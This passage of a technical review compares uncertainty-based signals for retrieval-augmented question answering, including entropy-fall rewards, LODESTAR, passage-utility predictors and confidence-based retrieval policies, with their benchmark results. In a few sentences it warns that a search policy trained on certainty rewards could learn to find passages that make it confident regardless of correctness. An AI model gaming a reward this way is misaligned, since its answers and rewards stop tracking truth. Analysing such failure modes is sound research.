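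With a 3-billion-parameter model, the reward raised the average score on seven question sets from 40.3% to 43.0%. The score is exact match, the share of answers identical to a known answer, ignoring details such as capitals and punctuation. IG-Search scored 2.5 points higher than AutoRefine, the method it extends, at 3 billion parameters and 2.1 points higher at 7 billion. But when Liang and colleagues compared the retrieved documents with an empty prompt instead of random documents, the score was 40.3%, the same as without the reward. They explain that an empty prompt also differs in length and layout, which affects the model's probabilities whatever the documents contain.

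### Rewarding a fall in entropy

Without a known answer, a reward can still measure whether the reader becomes more certain. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, develop this label-free version in theory. The model answers a question several times without any passages and several times with them, 12 samples each in their experiments. The reward is the fall in semantic entropy, the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning:

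$$\text{Gain}=\text{SE}(\text{question alone})-\text{SE}(\text{question and passages})$$

One of their questions asks where the band behind the album *Love Bites* was formed, and the known answer is Bolton. The probabilities below are invented to show what happens when one passage supports that answer and another misleads the model.

| | No passage | Supporting passage | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|
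| Bolton | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Manchester | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Sheffield | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Semantic entropy** | 1.03 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| **Fall in entropy** | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| **Change in log-probability of Bolton** | – | 1.10 | −1.79 |

Both passages receive the same reward for reducing entropy, even though one makes the model almost certain of a wrong answer.

Hu and colleagues prove that the expected fall in uncertainty is never negative for an ideal reasoner, which updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. They also prove that the falls from successive searches add up to the total fall. Language models aren't ideal reasoners, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this reward can be positive when a model becomes confidently wrong.

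For training, Hu and colleagues therefore switched to the quantity in the last row, the change in log-probability of the group that matches the known answer. The reward is 1 for an exact match, plus 0.6 times the average change over the searches. Computing either part requires the correct answer. They describe the method as free of manual retrieval annotations, but this only means that nobody has to label individual passages. Their experiments don't test the label-free version.

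Another reason to doubt that the label-free version would work well with GRPO is that the starting entropy cancels out. All the rollouts for a question have the same entropy without passages, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If the gains from successive searches add up as in the theory, this leaves only a reward for low entropy after the last search. Certainty rewards like this tend to collapse in long training. Here the policy also chooses the search queries, so it could learn to find passages that make it certain whether or not they are right.

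Adding the labelled reward raised Qwen2.5-3B's average score on seven question sets from 29.9%, when training rewarded only the final answer, to 34.6%. Every weight that Hu and colleagues tried for this reward scored higher than a weight of zero. However, the scores rose and fell irregularly as the weight increased, and the 34.6% comes from the weight that scored best on the same seven sets, 0.6, so 4.7 points may overstate the gain.

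The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 39.1%. Nearly 90% of its lead over the smaller version comes from Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions, and the larger version scored lower on four of the other six question sets. Comparisons with rival methods are even less certain. Hu and colleagues report an average of 21.7% for the 3-billion-parameter base version of AutoRefine, while Liang and colleagues report 40.5% on question sets with the same names.

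Rewarding each search separately could also undervalue a necessary first step when a question takes several steps. For the *Love Bites* question, the model must first find out that the band is Buzzcocks and then where Buzzcocks formed. Hu and colleagues found that the two passages together produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains.

### Confident answers from misleading passages

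In *LODESTAR* (2026), Hsu, Ko and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten passages for each of 5,008 questions, one passage at a time. For each question, they kept the answer whose first token the model was most certain of (lowest entropy). A passage counted as misleading only if two larger language models both judged it so. The table shows F1 (word overlap with the known answer) and how often each selection rule chose a misleading passage.

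| Rule for choosing the passage | F1 | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.327 | 28.9% |
| Retriever's top passage | 0.477 | – |
| Largest fall in entropy (IGP) | 0.484 | – |
| Lowest first-token entropy | 0.515 | 30.3% |
| Lowest entropy, with LODESTAR's added text | 0.534 | 26.0% |
| Oracle | 0.729 | – |

IGP, an earlier label-free method, comes closest to testing a fall in entropy as a signal. It ranks passages by how much they lower the reader's entropy, averaged over the tokens of a short answer. The starting entropy, measured without a passage, is the same for all ten, so the ranking depends only on the entropy after reading, as in the GRPO argument above.

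Choosing passages by entropy beat the retriever's ranking without any labels, but it picked misleading passages slightly more often than random choice. Both results are possible because many passages are neither misleading nor helpful. Choosing by entropy evidently avoids many of these, which raises the share of right answers without reducing the share of misleading passages.

Hsu and colleagues make the stronger claim that a misleading passage lowers the reader's entropy. Entropy averaged 1.22 nats for misleading passages and 1.33 for all others. But the others include irrelevant passages, which could leave the reader unsure, so this doesn't show that misleading passages make the reader more certain than supporting ones do. The entropy rule also didn't favour misleading passages consistently. It chose them about 3 points more often than chance on three of the question sets, as often as chance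 on TriviaQA, and 2.5 points less often on SQuAD. There is strong evidence that low entropy fails to screen out misleading passages, but weaker evidence that it generally favours them.

A better retriever doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because a passage can match a question closely and still contain the wrong fact. Misleading passages made up 20.3% of the top ten with an older retriever, Contriever, and 35.0% with a newer retriever followed by a reranker, a model that reorders the retrieved passages.

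LODESTAR's remedy leaves the reader unchanged and inserts a short fixed text between the passage and the question. GRPO trains a 4-billion-parameter model to write this text, rewarding candidates that raise the reader's entropy on misleading passages relative to supporting ones. In one example, the chosen text raised the entropy of a misleading passage from 0.0013 to 0.0121 nats and that of a supporting passage from 0.0021 to 0.0039. The misleading passage's entropy minus the supporting passage's rose from −0.0008 to 0.0082, and this increase of 0.0090 is the question's contribution to the reward. The supporting passage now had the lower entropy, so the lowest-entropy rule chose the right answer.

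Only training requires labels. A passage counts as supporting only if the reader's answer from it matches the known answer, and the two judges label which passages are misleading. Hsu and colleagues trained on 1,939 questions from one question set, and F1 improved on all five sets. The improvement of 0.019 closes about 9% of the gap between choosing by entropy and the oracle.

Which text helps also depends on the reader. Hsu and colleagues trained a separate text for each of three readers with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each reader improved with its own text, but some texts lowered a different reader's F1.

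### Predicting whether a passage will help

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata take a more direct approach and train a small model to predict how useful a passage will be to a particular reader. The reader answers each training question from one passage at a time, and the passage's utility is

$$v=\frac{a+e}{2}$$

Here $a$ is 1 if a larger model judges the answer correct and 0 otherwise, and $e$ is another model's estimate of the probability that the passage supports the answer. For a new question with several passages, the confidence in the answer is the highest predicted utility of any passage. The table averages AUROC over six question sets.

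| Signal | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| P(True) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Passage utility | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Predicted passage utility does best on average for all three readers, and it doesn't require sampling several answers. Its advantage is greatest on questions about things that don't exist, where the reader can give a confident answer and then judge it to be true. On those questions, with Gemma as the reader, P(True) scored 0.62 and passage utility scored 0.81.

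The comparison favours the predictor, because Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained a separate one for each reader and question set, using judgments of correctness based on known answers. Most of the benefit comes from those judgments. On development data, the predictor for Gemma reached an AUROC of 0.77 when trained on correctness alone, close to the full method's 0.79. When the ranking part of the training used only the support scores, AUROC fell to 0.71.

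The predictor also worked as a reranker. When Gemma read only the top one, three or five of ten passages, it answered more questions correctly with the predictor's ranking than with the retriever's.

### Deciding whether to retrieve

A reader's uncertainty before it sees any passages can help decide whether to search at all. Voloshyn's entropy threshold, described earlier, used uncertainty this way, but it was mostly compared with always retrieving. In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) set a harder test, in which a confidence rule has to beat the best policy that ignores the question, such as always reading two passages or retrieving for a random half of the questions.

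They measure confidence as the average log-probability of the answer the reader gives without passages. They used labelled questions to choose the confidence thresholds that determine whether the system reads zero, one or five passages, then tested those thresholds on other questions. With an average budget of half a passage per question, the confidence-based policy was more accurate than the simple policies in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. With a budget of one passage or more, it brought substantial gains only when the passages came from a large Wikipedia index.

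The TriviaQA results below show why. "Rescued" is the share of all questions where five passages turned a wrong answer into a right one, and "harmed" is the share where they did the opposite. The last column is the advantage of the confidence rule with a budget of two passages. All other figures are percentages.

| Reader and source | No passages | Five passages | Rescued | Harmed | Gain (points) |
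|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, each question's own documents | 54.1 | 84.1 | 33.7 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wikipedia | 54.1 | 55.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, Wikipedia | 68.2 | 61.6 | 9.2 | 15.8 | 1.0 |

With no limit on retrieval, a perfect rule for when to retrieve would answer correctly every question that can be answered correctly either with retrieval or without it. Its advantage over always retrieving or never retrieving, whichever is more accurate, therefore equals the smaller of the rescued and harmed shares. That advantage is 13.2 points in the second row but only 3.7 in the first, where retrieval does so little harm that always retrieving is almost as accurate as the perfect rule.

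Confidence is a much better guide to whether to retrieve than to how many passages to retrieve. Among questions where the first passage changed whether the answer was right, low confidence separated the answers it corrected from those it made wrong with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. For the step from one passage to five, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.58, close to chance. The retriever's similarity scores sometimes did better at that step, reaching 0.69 on one set.

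The rule also takes time, because the reader has to answer every question once without passages. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, that answer took 107 milliseconds, compared with 132 for retrieving and reading one passage. A rule that chooses between these two options saves time only if it skips retrieval for more than 81% of questions. When Dong and colleagues allowed the simple policies the same average time, the confidence rule kept its advantage in only three settings. In all three, the passages came from Wikipedia and the rule skipped retrieval for most questions.

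### How large does the reader have to be?

Two experiments trained part of a retrieval system on a reader's answers and compared readers of different sizes. In *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a reranker with a method called RRPO. The table gives exact-match scores, in per cent, on HotpotQA, whose questions usually require several documents. The rows show which Qwen2.5 reader answered the test questions, and the last two columns show which one provided the feedback in training.

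| Reader at test time | No RRPO | Feedback from 3B | Feedback from 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 22.59 | 23.36 | 23.66 |
| 7 billion | 28.24 | 29.47 | 30.03 |
| 14 billion | 31.83 | 33.09 | 33.26 |

Feedback from the larger reader was slightly better in every row, even when the smaller one answered the test questions. When the 7-billion-parameter reader answered them, the smaller reader's feedback still produced about 70% of the gain. Repeated training runs in that setting had a standard deviation of 0.09, so the difference of 0.56 is probably real, but the difference of 0.17 in the last row may not be.

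In *QAgent*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) got a different result when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write search queries. In the last stage of training, a separate reader with fixed parameters answers from the passages the model has found, and its answer determines most of the reward. Training was more stable with a 7-billion-parameter reader, but results were better overall with a 3-billion-parameter reader. Jiang and colleagues suggest that if a small reader can answer correctly, the passages must contain enough information. A larger reader may also know more of the answers already, so the search model can earn a reward for a poor search. In their tests without retrieval, the larger reader answered 20.8% of questions correctly and the smaller one 17.0%.

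RRPO and QAgent both compute rewards from known answers rather than from uncertainty. RRPO's reward adds exact match, F1 and a term for whether the known answer appears in the response. QAgent's combines exact match with half a point if the known answer appears anywhere in the searching model's output. Neither method needs labels for individual passages, but both need a correct answer to every training question. Their results show that a small reader can give useful feedback when its answers are checked against known ones. They don't show that the reader's uncertainty would be enough by itself, because a reward based only on uncertainty wouldn't penalise confident mistakes.

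The more direct evidence on uncertainty doesn't consistently favour larger readers. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with Wikipedia, the confidence of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B predicted about equally well whether the first passage would help or harm. The AUROCs were 0.74 for the 8B model and 0.71 for the 32B model on TriviaQA, and 0.68 and 0.69 on Natural Questions.

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata compared Gemma 2 readers with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all given retrieved passages. Most signals based on answer probabilities were noticeably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in the largest reader, which made fewer errors but was more confident. P(True), which is based on asking the reader whether its answer is true, worked better in the largest reader. Asking a larger reader this question may therefore be a better way to judge retrieved documents without labels than measuring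 its entropy.
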